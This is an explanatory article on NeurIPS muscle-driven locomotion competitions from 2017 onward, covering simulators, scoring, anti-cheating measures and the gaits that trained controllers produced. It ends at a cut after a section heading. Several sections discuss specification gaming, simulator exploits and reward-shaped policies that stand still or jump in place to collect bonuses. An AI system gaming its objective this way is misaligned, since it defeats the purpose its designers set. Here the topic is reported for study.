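# Musculoskeletal locomotion competitions from Learning to Run to MyoChallenge

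## How a muscle-driven simulation is controlled and scored

In musculoskeletal locomotion competitions, entrants write controllers that make a simulated human body walk, run or kick by exciting its muscles. NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, has hosted them since 2017. The first three rounds, from 2017 to 2019, ran in OpenSim, a Stanford University simulator that biomechanics researchers use to study movement. A later series, MyoChallenge, has set tasks for simulated legs since 2023 and runs in MyoSuite, a newer and much faster simulator.

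The organisers of the first round, Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, argued in *Learning to Run challenge* (2018) that software able to generate realistic human movement could help clinicians plan surgery and engineers prototype assistive devices. They chose muscles over the joint motors of most simulated robots, partly because they conjectured that realistic muscles would produce more realistic movement.

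### Bones, joints and muscles

A musculoskeletal model is a simulated skeleton that muscles move. Its bones are rigid bodies that meet at joints, and each independent way the skeleton can move is one degree of freedom. The 2017 body had seven rigid parts: a single block for the pelvis, torso and head, and an upper leg, a lower leg and a foot on each side. Six of its nine degrees of freedom were the bending of the hips, knees and ankles, and the other three let the pelvis travel forward, move up and down, and tilt. The body moved only in a vertical plane, so it could fall forward but not sideways.

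Eighteen muscles, nine per leg, drove this skeleton. A muscle can only pull, so each joint needs muscles on opposing sides, whereas a single motor could turn it both ways. Many muscles also cross two joints. The hamstrings, for example, pull on both the hip and the knee, so a controller cannot use them to move one without affecting the other. Springs represented the ligaments and resisted only when a joint bent very far. Two small spheres on each foot touched the ground, which pushed back harder the deeper and faster a sphere sank into it.

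Kidziński and colleagues give the force of each muscle as

F = Fmax · ( a · f_active(l) · f_velocity(v) + f_passive(l) )

Here Fmax is the greatest force the muscle can produce while its length stays constant, which ranged from 557 to 9,594 newtons in the 2017 body. The activation a runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the muscle is contracting. The factor f_active(l) depends on the muscle's length l, because a muscle pulls less strongly when it is very short or very long. The factor f_velocity(v) depends on the speed v at which the length is changing, because a muscle pulls harder while being stretched than while shortening. The term f_passive(l) is the elastic resistance of a muscle stretched past a certain length, and it acts even at zero activation.

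In an invented example, a muscle has an Fmax of 4,000 newtons and an activation of 0.5. Its length gives an f_active of 0.9, its shortening speed gives an f_velocity of 0.6, and there is no passive force. It pulls with 4,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1,080 newtons. If the leg swings faster and f_velocity drops to 0.3, the pull halves although the activation has not changed. The same command from a controller therefore has different effects at different moments of a stride.

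A controller does not set the activation directly, either. It sends an excitation, a signal between 0 and 1, and the activation follows with a delay. Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, write out a common form of this rule, in which u is the excitation:

da/dt = (u − a) / τ

The time constant τ is 10 milliseconds × (0.5 + 1.5a) while the activation rises, and 40 milliseconds ÷ (0.5 + 1.5a) while it falls. By this equation, a resting muscle under full excitation reaches an activation of about 0.62 after 10 milliseconds and 0.9 after 33. When the excitation stops, the muscle takes about 94 milliseconds to fall from full activation to 0.1. Activation falls more slowly because, as OpenSim's *First-Order Activation Dynamics* explains, a muscle relaxes by taking calcium back into storage, which is slower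 than releasing it. In 2017 the controller issued new excitations every 10 milliseconds, so under these constants it would have had to switch a muscle off about nine decisions before the muscle had to be relaxed.

### Many activations, one movement

The human body has far more muscles than its joints strictly need, with about 600 muscles for about 300 joints (Caggiano, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *MyoSuite*). Suppose that a knee needs a turning force, or torque, of 30 newton-metres to straighten, and that the muscles in front and behind both pull 4 centimetres from the joint's centre. The front muscle could pull with 1,000 newtons against 250 from behind, since (1,000 − 250) × 0.04 = 30, or with 1,500 against 750. Both turn the knee identically, but the second is more tiring. *A Tuning-Free Variational Framework for Muscle Redundancy Resolution* (2026) defines muscle redundancy as the existence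 of infinitely many activation patterns for one joint torque.

Wei and colleagues trained 50 policies to make a whole-body model with 700 muscles reproduce one man's recorded walk. Some policies only had to copy the motion, some had to copy it using little muscular power, and some also had to match the electrical activity recorded from ten of his muscle groups. All three groups produced nearly the same joint angles, and the forces under the feet correlated with the measured ones at 0.83 to 0.85. Muscle activity differed much more. Its average correlation with the recordings was 0.48 for plain copying, 0.57 with the power penalty and 0.97 for the policies trained to match it. The 0.97 is not independent confirmation, because the training imposed that match. The results show that a simulated gait can look right at every joint while its muscles work differently from the walker's.

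*On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) argues that muscles are less redundant than researchers once believed, because the activations that can produce a given set of torques form a tightly structured set, and because a natural movement also fixes how far each muscle must lengthen and when its reflexes must be suppressed. Activation delay limits the choice further, since a muscle cannot switch instantly from one solution to another. These are fair points about the nervous system, but in simulation the 50 policies still found many different solutions.

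Researchers usually choose among the many possible muscle activation patterns by minimizing effort, computed as the sum of the squared or cubed activations. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) point out in *Lambda-Hold Control* that this gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the one the nervous system uses, and that the resulting activations often correlate only weakly with measured ones. An effort penalty in a competition score therefore discourages unnecessary tensing but cannot by itself ensure humanlike muscle activations.

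### How a controller learns

The leading entrants in 2017 trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step, the simulator outputs an observation, a list of numbers that describe the body and its surroundings. The controller then outputs an action, here one excitation for each muscle. The simulator advances the physics by a short time step and returns a reward, a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an attempt, often giving later rewards less weight. In 2017 an observation had 41 numbers, an action had 18, and an attempt lasted at most ten seconds, or 1,000 steps.

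Two algorithms recur among the entries. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains one network to predict the reward an action will lead to and another to choose the action with the best prediction. It can learn from old attempts repeatedly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gathers fresh attempts with the current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions that did better than expected, limiting the size of each shift. Of nine top teams that described their methods in 2017, six built on DDPG and the other three on PPO. Kidziński and colleagues suspect that the slow simulator favoured algorithms that need less data.

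Learning by trial and error is harder for a muscle-driven model than for a robot. The learner explores by adding random noise to its actions, and when each muscle receives independent noise, the small pulls on opposite sides of a joint largely cancel. Lee and colleagues explain that the muscles then twitch a great deal while the limbs make few new movements.

### Score and training reward

Organisers rank entries by a score, but entrants can train their controllers on a different reward, and most have reason to. Suppose the score is the distance covered in ten seconds. An untrained controller lets the body fall almost at once, so the score gives it little to learn from. An entrant might therefore add a bonus of 0.01 for every time step the body stays upright. Adding terms like this to steer learning is called reward shaping.

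A policy that runs at 2 metres per second and falls after three seconds earns a training reward of 9, from 6 metres of distance and 300 bonuses of 0.01 each. A policy that stands still for the full ten seconds collects 1,000 bonuses and earns a higher training reward, 10, even though the competition would give it a score of 0 and the runner a score of 6.

Reward shaping can be simple. Lee and colleagues got a simulated body to sprint in a human-like way using only a reward that rose exponentially with forward speed and shrank with sideways drift. Their policy also had help from a simulated stretch reflex. Instead of setting excitations, the policy set a threshold length for each muscle, and the reflex excited any muscle that exceeded its threshold. Even this simple reward is not equivalent to distance. A body that spends equal time at 2 and 6 metres per second covers the same ground as one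 that holds 4, but would receive nearly four times the reward.

### Four kinds of odd behaviour

Trained policies often move strangely, and the causes are easy to confuse.

Specification gaming means earning a high score by satisfying the scoring rule as written while defeating its purpose. If organisers want fast runners but score average forward speed up to the moment of a fall, a policy that throws the body forward and falls within half a second might outscore every policy that runs. The simulator would be working correctly, and the fault would be in the scoring rule.

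A simulator exploit is specification gaming that relies on an error or simplification in the simulated physics. Exploits are an obvious risk when the simulated ground pushes back according to how deep a foot has sunk. For example, a policy could stamp so hard that the foot sinks far into the ground in a single time step, and the ground then throws the body forward with energy that no muscle supplied. A practical test is to rerun the policy with shorter time steps or a more exact contact model and see whether the exploit still works.

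Whether an unnatural gait, meaning one that people do not use, counts as gaming the score depends on what the organisers said they wanted. If the score counts metres, a simulated body might cover the whole course in two-footed hops without exploiting any flaw in the physics. If the organisers wanted only distance, the hopping is odd but legitimate. The case is less clear if they also hoped for human-like running, as Kidziński and colleagues did, because the score barely measures that.

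A local optimum is a behaviour that small changes only make worse, so training stays there even though something better exists. A policy in a local optimum can score well or poorly. The statue above is in one. A body that ran upright for the full ten seconds would score 20 for the metres it covered plus 10 in bonuses, three times the statue's reward, but learning to run starts with clumsy steps that end in early falls and score less than standing.

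### OpenSim and MyoSuite

OpenSim grew out of the study of real movement. Researchers use it to estimate which forces produced a recorded motion and to compute the motion that follows from given muscle signals. The competitions needed only the second calculation, repeated many times, and OpenSim was slow at it. Kidziński and colleagues attribute this to its detailed ground contact and muscle dynamics and its numerical precision. Some entrants in 2017 lowered the simulator's accuracy on their own machines to make it run faster.

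MuJoCo, the physics engine under MyoSuite, comes from robotics and machine learning, where speed and contact with objects matter most, and it lacked good models of the human body. Ikkala and Hämäläinen (2020), in *Converting Biomechanical Models from OpenSim to MuJoCo*, wrote a converter whose output ran up to 600 times faster than the OpenSim originals. Caggiano and colleagues built MyoSuite's first models, of a finger, an elbow and a hand, in a similar way. They copied the bones and muscle attachments, then tuned the muscles' leverage and strength to match the OpenSim versions. The remaining force errors averaged about 2 per cent of peak force for the elbow and 4 per cent for the hand. The new models ran between 70 and 4,000 times faster than the OpenSim versions. This speed advantage grew as the researchers added copies of the muscles, which matters for bodies with 80 or 290 muscles.

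MuJoCo's speed comes with simplifications. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) states that the MyoSuite bodies used in the competitions have infinitely stiff tendons, whereas OpenSim's tendons stretch. The MyoSuite bodies therefore cannot store energy in a tendon at one point of a stride and return it at another, as human runners do. *Beyond Kinematics* (Ahmad, Borden and Tucker, 2026) adds that MuJoCo advances at a fixed rate of 1,000 steps a second, whereas the more detailed muscle simulator in its comparison adjusts its steps to control the error and averages about 7,000. Modellers can replace the stiff tendons, and *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already runs a MuJoCo body with 416 muscles and elastic tendons.

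### The rounds

The first MyoChallenge, held in 2022, was a contest in handling objects (*MyoChallenge 2022*, 2022). The series added a contest for legs the following year. Its leg model, MyoLeg, has 80 muscles under a rigid upper body, and researchers have validated it against an OpenSim model, according to *KINESIS* (2025). The model used in the 2019 competition had only 22 muscles, according to *OstrichRL* (2021).

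| Year | Name | Simulator | Body | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Learning to Run | OpenSim | Planar, 18 muscles | Run as far as possible past obstacles |
| 2018 | AI for Prosthetics | OpenSim | Three-dimensional, one artificial leg | Follow a commanded velocity |
| 2019 | Learn to Move: Walk Around | OpenSim | Three-dimensional, 22 muscles | Follow changing velocity commands with little effort |
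| 2023 | MyoChallenge, leg track | MyoSuite | MyoLeg, 80 muscles | Chase an opponent |
| 2024 | MyoChallenge, leg track | MyoSuite | Legs with a powered prosthesis | Cross rough ground |
| 2025 | MyoChallenge, soccer track | MyoSuite | MyoLeg and a muscled trunk, 290 muscles | Score a penalty kick |

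## Learning to Run, 2017: the rules, the score and the grading

The first round opened on 16 June 2017 and closed on 13 November, two weeks after the end date NeurIPS had announced. It drew 442 teams and 2,154 submissions, and Kidziński and colleagues believed no earlier reinforcement learning competition had attracted as many participants. Entrants had to write a controller to move the planar, 18-muscle body as far as possible along an obstacle course in ten seconds. They trained it on their own computers and submitted it through crowdAI, a contest platform now called AIcrowd.

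### The preliminary contest

The organisers first held a smaller contest under similar rules to test whether reinforcement learning could control a muscle-driven body. It appears to be the one described on AIcrowd's *Learning How to Walk* page. The body there also had 18 muscles, but an attempt lasted at most five seconds instead of ten and ended if the pelvis sank below 0.7 metres. The score was the distance the pelvis travelled, in centimetres, with no deduction for strain on the joints.

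The rules on AIcrowd let entrants change the training reward, for example by adding a penalty for falling. Entrants could also change the body during training, such as by restricting the pelvis's vertical movement, as long as the finished controller worked on the official version. They could not use recordings of people walking, or design the movements or muscle activations by hand.

Kidziński and colleagues concluded that existing methods were good enough for the main contest. They gave its entrants working examples of two of these methods, DDPG and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. Their baseline submission scored 20.08, an average speed of about 2 metres per second, which is close to the speed at which people switch from walking to running. The best entries eventually ran more than twice as fast, and some of the contest's problems appeared only at those speeds.

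### The course

The obstacles were soft balls fixed in place. A foot could sink partway into a ball, which pushed back in proportion to the overlap. The simulator chose each ball's position and size at random. The centre lay anywhere from 25 centimetres below the ground to 25 centimetres above it, and the radius was 5 centimetres plus a random amount that averaged 5 more. These formulas put about 30 per cent of the balls wholly underground, where they could hardly matter, and another 30 per cent wholly above the ground, where they could catch a swinging foot. The remaining 40 per cent or so broke the surface.

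The first three balls were each 1 to 5 metres from the start, and each later ball was 2 to 4 metres beyond the one before. A course with three balls therefore had all its obstacles in the first five metres. On a course with ten, the last ball was about 25 metres from the start on average and never beyond 33, so a body that covered 45 metres typically ran the last 20 without obstacles.

The other difficulty was that the organisers varied the strength of the psoas, a muscle that bends the hip and swings the leg forward, to imitate muscle weakness. According to a copy of the contest's instructions in GitHub's *osim-rl*, the simulator multiplied the strength of each psoas by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and kept the result for the whole attempt. Each muscle was therefore as likely to be stronger than normal as weaker, its strength rarely differed from normal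 by more than a fifth, and the left and right legs could differ. The controller did not have to infer the two strengths, because the observation included them.

The observation described only the next ball, by its distance, height and radius. A ball disappeared from the observation once the pelvis had passed it, even if the trailing foot still had to clear it, so Adam Stelmaszczyk, who entered with Piotr Jarosik, added a memory of the previous ball. The observation also left out how hard the feet pressed on the ground, which the pair estimated themselves. An entrant who writes as ctmakro considered this information critical to running and complained that the organisers had refused to supply it. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik also added the missing velocities and accelerations, and in total their controller received 82 numbers at each step instead of 41.

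An attempt ended after ten seconds or when the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres, which counted as a fall. A fall carried no separate penalty, so the entrant kept the distance covered so far and lost only the remaining time.

### A penalty that cost almost nothing

Kidziński and colleagues define the score as

score = X(T) − λ ∫₀ᵀ √L(t) dt

X(T) is the pelvis's position along the track, in metres, when the attempt ends at time T. L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t, and λ is a constant that sets how many metres are deducted for a given strain. The ligament penalty was meant to discourage extreme joint angles that would injure a real runner.

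The organisers set λ to 10⁻⁷. They acknowledge that this was far too low because of an early mistake in the system, so ligament forces counted for less than they had planned.

If √L stays at one million for the full ten seconds, the ligament penalty is 10⁻⁷ × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 metre. The strongest muscle could pull with 9,594 newtons, so the ligaments would have to bear about a hundred times that load throughout the run for the entrant to lose one metre. A constant √L of 1,000 gives a penalty of one millimetre. The comparison with a muscle is loose, because the paper refers to forces but the ligaments were rotational springs, which resist with a torque. However, a runner's knee muscles produce torques of a few hundred newton-metres at most, and the penalty at such loads is negligible in any units.

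It is not certain how the software applied the formula. The instructions on GitHub describe a reward at every step, minus the ligament penalty. If the program subtracted 10⁻⁷ × √L at each of the 1,000 steps without multiplying by the step length, the penalty was a hundred times larger than the formula implies. Even then, a constant √L of 10,000, a load far beyond anything in human running, would reduce the score by only a metre.

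The same instructions also define the penalty with a different weight, perhaps the one the organisers had intended, as the sum of the ligament forces over all steps divided by 1,000. Under that rule, a ligament force of 100 lasting a tenth of a second would have taken one metre off the score, instead of the thousandth of a millimetre it took off under the published formula.

Entrants seem to have ignored the penalty for straining the knees. Stelmaszczyk describes the final score as the number of metres the pelvis moved, and ctmakro describes the reward as exactly the distance gained at each step. The score also left out effort, though the organisers later suggested adding energy expenditure. Because the score as implemented barely penalised injury or fatigue, a controller could strain its knees at every stride or tense muscles it did not need without measurably lowering its score, and without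 exploiting the simulated physics. Any realism in the gaits therefore had to come from the muscles and the skeleton.

### What the organisers expected as cheating

Kidziński and colleagues expected cheating to come mainly from tracking. An entrant could take a recording of a person running, or draw up a plausible run by hand, and build a controller that only steered the body along it. The competition's goal was for controllers to learn to run, and a tracking controller might score well without learning to do so. The rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2017* page therefore banned external datasets, such as recordings of people walking.

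In addition to the ban, the organisers kept the seed and difficulty of the final course from entrants. The seed was a number from which the simulator generated the arrangement of balls on each course, and entrants could generate as many practice courses as they liked. The organisers reasoned that a controller based solely on tracking would be very unlikely to succeed on unfamiliar ground.

Unknown obstacles stop a controller that only replays a fixed run from working, but they would not stop an entrant from starting with a recording and then training the controller to cope with the balls. They also offer less protection on a course where all the obstacles lie in the first five metres. Only the ban on experimental data covered those cases, and the organisers backed it with a rule that the winners had to release their code and trained models. They dropped the ban a year later.

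The second worry was tampering, since an entrant who ran the official simulation at home could weaken gravity or remove the balls. In the Open Stage, the first phase of the contest, the simulation therefore ran on the organisers' server. Entrants could control only the muscles: the server sent an observation, the entrant's computer sent back excitations, and this repeated until the body fell or time ran out.

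The server graded every Open Stage submission on the same three courses, and each attempt returned observations that showed where the balls were. An entrant could have mapped the courses over several submissions and trained a controller for those exact layouts. The organisers limited submissions to prevent this, although their paper gives the limit as five a day in one place and one a day in another. Most teams made fewer than five submissions over the whole contest, so neither limit would have restricted them much.

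### From the Open Stage to the Play-off

The Play-off, a second phase lasting about a week, closed the gap by having entrants submit their controllers instead of connecting from their own machines. Each team packed its controller and everything it needed into a Docker container, a software package that runs the same way on any computer. The organisers ran it beside a second container that held the simulation, on a private network with no outside connection. Entrants never had access to the test courses, and the organisers could run as many simulations as they needed, with the same seeds for every team.

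The organisers chose to run ten simulations per submission, or twenty if teams tied for first place. Ten proved enough because the top three teams' scores varied little from one simulation to the next. The limit on submissions differs between sources. Kidziński and colleagues give three in total, whereas the rules on AIcrowd allow five successful submissions "instead of 3", plus two failed ones. The wording suggests that the organisers raised the limit from three.

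Containers are harder to prepare than a connection to a server, and the organisers required them only in the Play-off because they feared that asking for them earlier would drive participants away. All of the top ten from the Open Stage prepared one. ctmakro complained that the organisers had given entrants the system a week before the deadline and expected them to help find its faults.

The organisers also widened entry to the second phase, the Play-off. According to the instructions on GitHub, only the top ten would advance, but by the time the phase began, anyone who had scored at least 15 points could enter. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik, for example, qualified from 63rd place with 17.51 metres. The threshold was lower than the 20.08 scored by the organisers' own baseline, so controllers that were far from running well could enter.

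The course became harder, with ten balls instead of three. Kidziński and colleagues say the two-phase design let them adjust the difficulty after seeing how entrants performed. ctmakro gives a more practical explanation, saying that more balls made the simulation much slower and that the server could not handle ten during the Open Stage. Both explanations may be true.

ctmakro's objection to the change was that practice on three balls does not prepare a controller for ten. The organisers, on this account, assumed that a controller able to handle three could handle more of the same. But a body that starts from rest meets the first three balls in its first five metres, while it is still gaining speed, and meets the other seven at full speed. The positions of the balls support this criticism, and ctmakro expected every serious entrant to have to train again, with less than half a month to do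 it.

The team USTC-IMCL had the best Open Stage score, 44.61 metres. NNAISENSE, an AI company whose team had been fifth with 42.71 metres, won the Play-off with 45.96 metres. The extra balls in the Play-off evidently did not slow the strongest controllers much, though the teams had also had more time to train. USTC-IMCL was not among the three prize winners.

### Training with looser physics

OpenSim's slowness affected the contest as much as any rule. Sharada Mohanty, one of the organisers, told Computer Vision News (2018) that the simulation ran about 1,600 times slower than the MuJoCo humanoids researchers commonly use. Stelmaszczyk found that OpenSim took about 99 per cent of the training time, so faster neural network software was useless.

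The simulation was slowest for good runners. ctmakro reports that simulating a slow body was bearable, but that a fast one drove its feet into the ground so hard that a single step could take up to three minutes to compute. For a body covering 40 metres, ctmakro gives an average of 15 seconds per step. That figure is probably too high for the contest as a whole, because the Play-off rules allowed eight hours for ten simulations, or less than three seconds per step, and the winning controller finished. Even so, the Open Stage server cut off many submissions. The organisers raised the time limit from 10 minutes to 20 and then to 90, and ctmakro says they took a long time to realise that the slow simulation was causing the errors.

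The cause is the integrator, the part of the simulator that advances the body through time. It cannot solve the equations of motion exactly, so it takes a small step, estimates the error, and tries a smaller step if the error exceeds a set tolerance. Carmichael Ong, another organiser, explained in a later forum thread, *Environment slowing down?*, that sudden large changes in force slow the integrator down, such as when a foot drives quickly into the ground or a joint bends past its normal range.

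Qin Yongliang, who seems to be the person behind the name ctmakro, published a line of code that loosened OpenSim's tolerance from the official 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik rebuilt OpenSim with this change and found it ran about three times faster. They worried that a controller trained with the looser tolerance would do worse on the organisers' server, which still used 0.1 per cent, but they noticed no significant difference in the scores.

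Their observation is only partly reassuring, because they published no side-by-side figures and their controller was slow. It covered 18.62 metres in the Play-off and finished 22nd. The errors from a loose tolerance should be largest when a foot hits the ground hard, and this happens less often when the body moves slowly. Mohanty said more broadly that controllers learned efficient movement even when entrants trained them on the less precise build, and that the organisers might offer a faster version themselves. Ong described entrants who began training with loose physics and then refined the controller at the original setting, and he warned that too loose a setting causes problems.

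None of the organisers treated the practice as cheating. They gave Qin a special mention for helping other participants to get started, and by 2019 the tolerance was an ordinary setting that entrants could change in the training software, according to the forum thread *speed of training*. The practice was not a simulator exploit either, because official scores came from the more exact physics. A controller that had learned to exploit errors at a tolerance of 3 per cent would have lost that advantage on the server. The grading could not expose an exploit that also worked at 0.1 per cent, such as one that relied on how the simulated ground pushed back.

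### The search for exploits

The organisers, Kidziński and colleagues, report no simulator exploits in their account of the 2017 round. The main problems they list are the amount of computation the simulation needed, the risk of controllers overfitting to the test courses, and the dependence of scores on the random seed. The software did have faults. ctmakro, who helped find some of them, blames typing errors and misconceptions, and Stelmaszczyk mentions one that made the first reading of psoas strength differ from all the others until the organisers fixed it. These faults made training harder, but neither entrant describes anyone scoring higher because of them.

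The software's public record weakly supports the same conclusion. The tracker on GitHub lists four open issues, the latest from November 2021. They concern mismatched software versions, an error in an example script, the naming of variables in the observation, and a network that behaved differently on different machines. An exploit reported and fixed in 2017 would more probably be among the closed issues. The later instructions in GitHub's *osim-rl* list the changes that the organisers made for 2018 in response to comments on the first round. The list includes permission to use experimental data, a body that could fall sideways, and an artificial leg, but no fix for a loophole.

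## Learning to Run, 2017: the gaits that came out

NNAISENSE's winning controller moved the simulated body 45.97 metres in ten seconds from a standing start, an average of 4.6 metres per second. The organisers' baseline covered 20.08 metres. Sharada Mohanty noted in Computer Vision News that a person who can hold 4.5 metres per second qualifies for the Boston Marathon. But the simulated body had to hold that pace for only ten seconds, and a champion sprinter covers about 100 metres in that time. The lowest score in the contest was −0.81, from a body that finished behind its starting line.

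Few of the 442 teams came near the winner. In the ranking Kidziński and colleagues used for their analysis, five entries passed 40 metres, 19 more passed 30, and 23 more passed 25, so about one team in ten got beyond 25 metres.

### How NNAISENSE trained its runner

The winning team used PPO and trained its controller in stages. Jaśkowski, Lykkebø and Toklu, in *The Winning Solution for the Learning To Run Challenge 2017 by NNAISENSE*, call the first stage global policy optimisation. They launched several training runs, watched the resulting gaits, and took only the most promising one into the later stages. Training took at least a couple of weeks on a machine with 128 processors. They also lost the random seeds, and warn that all this makes the result hard to reproduce.

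Starting many runs and keeping the best is an old defence against local optima, because each run may settle into a different behaviour. Choosing by eye adds human judgement that is not in the score. The contest banned recordings of people, but an engineer watching ten simulated bodies knows what running looks like and may well discard a fast hopper. Jaśkowski and colleagues looked for promising runs, which need not have looked human. Even so, if the winning gait looks human, their selection may be part of the reason.

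NNAISENSE's computing power helps explain why PPO won a contest in which most teams preferred DDPG. The third-placed team, reason8, compared the methods on 20 processor threads, and DDPG clearly beat both PPO and TRPO (Pavlov, Kolesnikov and Plis, 2018, *Run, Skeleton, Run*). DDPG reuses old attempts, which matters most when simulation is scarce, and NNAISENSE had plenty of it. It trained for two weeks on 128 processors, or about 43,000 processor-hours. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik, who also used PPO, trained their final controller for a couple of days on 80 cores, or roughly 4,000 hours, and covered 18.62 metres. The two teams differed in more than computing power, but all the leaders needed a lot of it. ctmakro estimated that a million simulation steps of a fast body would take about 170 days on a single machine.

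NNAISENSE released three versions of its controller. The version Jaśkowski and colleagues call noisy averaged 43.53 metres, the plain one 43.23 and the robust one 41.52, about 4 per cent less than the plain one. All three averages are below the 45.97 metres from the Play-off, which used only ten simulations.

### The comparison with twenty runners

After the contest, Kidziński and colleagues reran the submitted controllers on flat ground with no muscle weakness. They ignored the first five seconds, when the body is still gaining speed, and divided the rest into gait cycles, each lasting from one foot's contact with the ground to the same foot's next contact. For each controller, they averaged the cycles and plotted the hip, knee and ankle angles over the average cycle. They compared these curves with measurements of 20 people running at 4.00 metres per second, the speed in their data closest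 to that of the best entries.

The paper sorts the controllers into three groups by score: over 40 metres (1st to 5th place), 30 to 40 (6th to 24th) and 25 to 30 (25th to 47th). The text gives the last group's upper limit as 40, but the figure caption gives 30, which fits the ranks. In all three groups, as in people, the joints straightened during the first 40 per cent of the gait cycle, as the leg pushed off, and bent during the remaining 60 per cent, as it swung forward clear of the ground. This is weak evidence of realism, because almost any body that moves forward on legs has to push off and then lift its legs.

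The simulated gaits differed from human ones at the hip and the knee. The hips bent further forward and stretched further back than human hips do. The knees were too bent when the foot landed and reached their greatest bend at around 80 per cent of the gait cycle, compared with 65 per cent in people. If a cycle lasts 0.7 seconds, a typical value for a human runner, that is about a tenth of a second late.

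Kidziński and colleagues suggest that the planar body may explain the hip motion. A person can swing a leg slightly outwards to clear the ground, but the simulated hip could only bend and straighten, so the whole leg had to come up higher. The balls may also explain it, since a controller that learned to lift its feet over obstacles may keep lifting them on flat ground if the score does not penalise high steps. The organisers' data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every entrant trained for a course with balls.

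The method could also have missed some oddities. The curves describe one leg at a time and do not record whether the legs alternate, so a two-footed hop could produce passable curves. Averaging the cycles hides a limp or an irregular stride, and the comparison covered only joint angles, not muscle activity or the forces under the feet. Speed also complicates the comparison for the lower groups, because a controller that scores 27 metres averages 2.7 metres per second, and people bend their joints less at that speed than at 4 metres per second.

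### Hopping

According to Mohanty in Computer Vision News, most of the leaders early in the contest used TRPO, and many of their policies got stuck in local optima and ended up hopping or moving in some other unusual way. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and in theory no update makes the policy worse. That guarantee is a handicap here, because a controller has to start moving the legs at different times to turn a hop into a run, and a body halfway between the two gaits will probably trip. An algorithm that accepts only steady improvement cannot get past that stage.

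*Learning to run*, an account by the AI company deepsense.ai, whose team finished sixth, describes how the team's controller learned to hop. The team rewarded the controller for every metre travelled. At first the body fell forwards or backwards at random. Then it fell only forwards, and after that it began to jump or take a first step. Finally it settled on jumping forward, which was quick and did not end in falls. The team wanted a runner, so it simplified the problem. It trained a fairly small network to walk along a straight path without ball obstacles, so that the controller would try moving the legs separately. It added running later, and then obstacles.

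The same team also used frame skipping, holding each action for several simulation steps. Its controller chose new excitations every four steps, or 40 milliseconds, according to *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018), a collection of eight teams' accounts. Pavlov and colleagues held each action for five steps.

One way frame skipping helps a muscle-driven body is by improving exploration. Muscle activation lags behind excitation, so a muscle that receives a new random excitation at every step mostly responds to the average of the recent ones. The average of four independent random values varies only half as much as a single value held for four steps, so a held action moves the limbs more and the agent learns more from it.

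Deciding less often also helps training take later rewards into account. Pavlov and colleagues multiplied the value of future rewards by 0.9 for each decision. With a decision every 50 milliseconds, a metre gained one second later counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of a metre gained now. With a decision every 10 milliseconds, it would count for 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, so training would give almost no credit to an awkward first step for making the next stride possible.

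Holding actions also slows reactions. At 4.6 metres per second, the body travels 18 centimetres between decisions with four-step actions and 23 with five-step actions. This delay seems minor for a runner that can see the next ball several metres ahead, and the high scores of the teams that held actions suggest the same.

Some entrants regarded hopping as a failure, but Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik deliberately tried to produce a kangaroo-like hopper. Their controller chose nine excitations for the right leg and copied them to the left, which halved the number of outputs. It trained poorly with PPO and coped badly with the balls. One likely reason is that the two psoas muscles usually differed in strength, so identical commands produced different movements. Another entrant, Henryk Michalewski, obtained a good hopper with a controller that could set all 18 excitations separately but still converged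 on hopping.

### Jumping in place and standing still

Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik had more trouble with a body that jumped without getting anywhere. They had replaced distance with velocity in the training reward, an idea from a DeepMind paper on simulated locomotion, because they thought it would favour covering the same ground in less time. The change should have made little difference in this contest, because the simulator already rewarded the distance gained in each 10-millisecond step, and velocity is that distance multiplied by 100. The multiplier does make the reward count for more relative to any bonuses, and learning algorithms can be sensitive to it. Pavlov and colleagues multiplied their own reward by ten after several attempts.

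Many of the pair's training runs ended with the body jumping on the spot. To fix this, they added a small reward for every time step the body stayed up, and the controller took its first steps. Stelmaszczyk does not explain in detail why this worked, but the bonus teaches balance, which lets the body try a step without immediately falling.

But with the bonus at 0.01 per step, some controllers learned to stand still for the full ten seconds, according to the teams' accounts collected by Kidziński and colleagues.

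The deepsense.ai team's controller also became too cautious when the team subtracted reward for falling. The official score included neither a bonus for staying up nor a penalty for falling. Both make any risky movement less attractive, including the clumsy first steps of a run.

### Legs that do not bend

The deepsense.ai controller learned to walk with straight knees, and Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik's models kept one or both legs straight. Neither team explains why, but the way the body was built may be the reason. The springs that stood in for ligaments stopped the knee from bending backwards, so a straight leg could carry the body's weight with little help from the thigh muscles, and the controller had fewer muscles to coordinate. People who stand for a long time lock their knees to spare their thigh muscles in the same way. A ligament penalty of the size the organisers intended might have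 pushed these controllers towards bent knees without the entrants' help.

Teams used reward shaping to correct these gaits. The deepsense.ai team added a reward for bending the knees, and *Learning to run* reports that this improved both performance and gait. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik penalised straight legs instead, but added the penalty too late to train with it for long. They also rewarded keeping the pelvis behind the head, because their models rocked the head back and forth and did not learn to lean forward. The whole upper body rocked, since the pelvis, torso and head were one rigid block.

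Such rewards build knowledge of human running into the controller within the rules and without recorded movement. The deepsense.ai team argued that its network had no other way to learn what walking should look like. Stelmaszczyk disliked the practice, which he called "reward hacking", and used it more heavily only near the end, when the scores were still poor. He found it easy to implement and quick to show results, but worried that it made the controller explore too little. Pavlov and colleagues also object that even a slight change to a reward can produce unexpected behaviour. The controllers that stood still to collect their bonus are an example.

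The thirteen solutions from the following year's round, collected in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), still relied on reward shaping and frame skipping.

### One leg does the work

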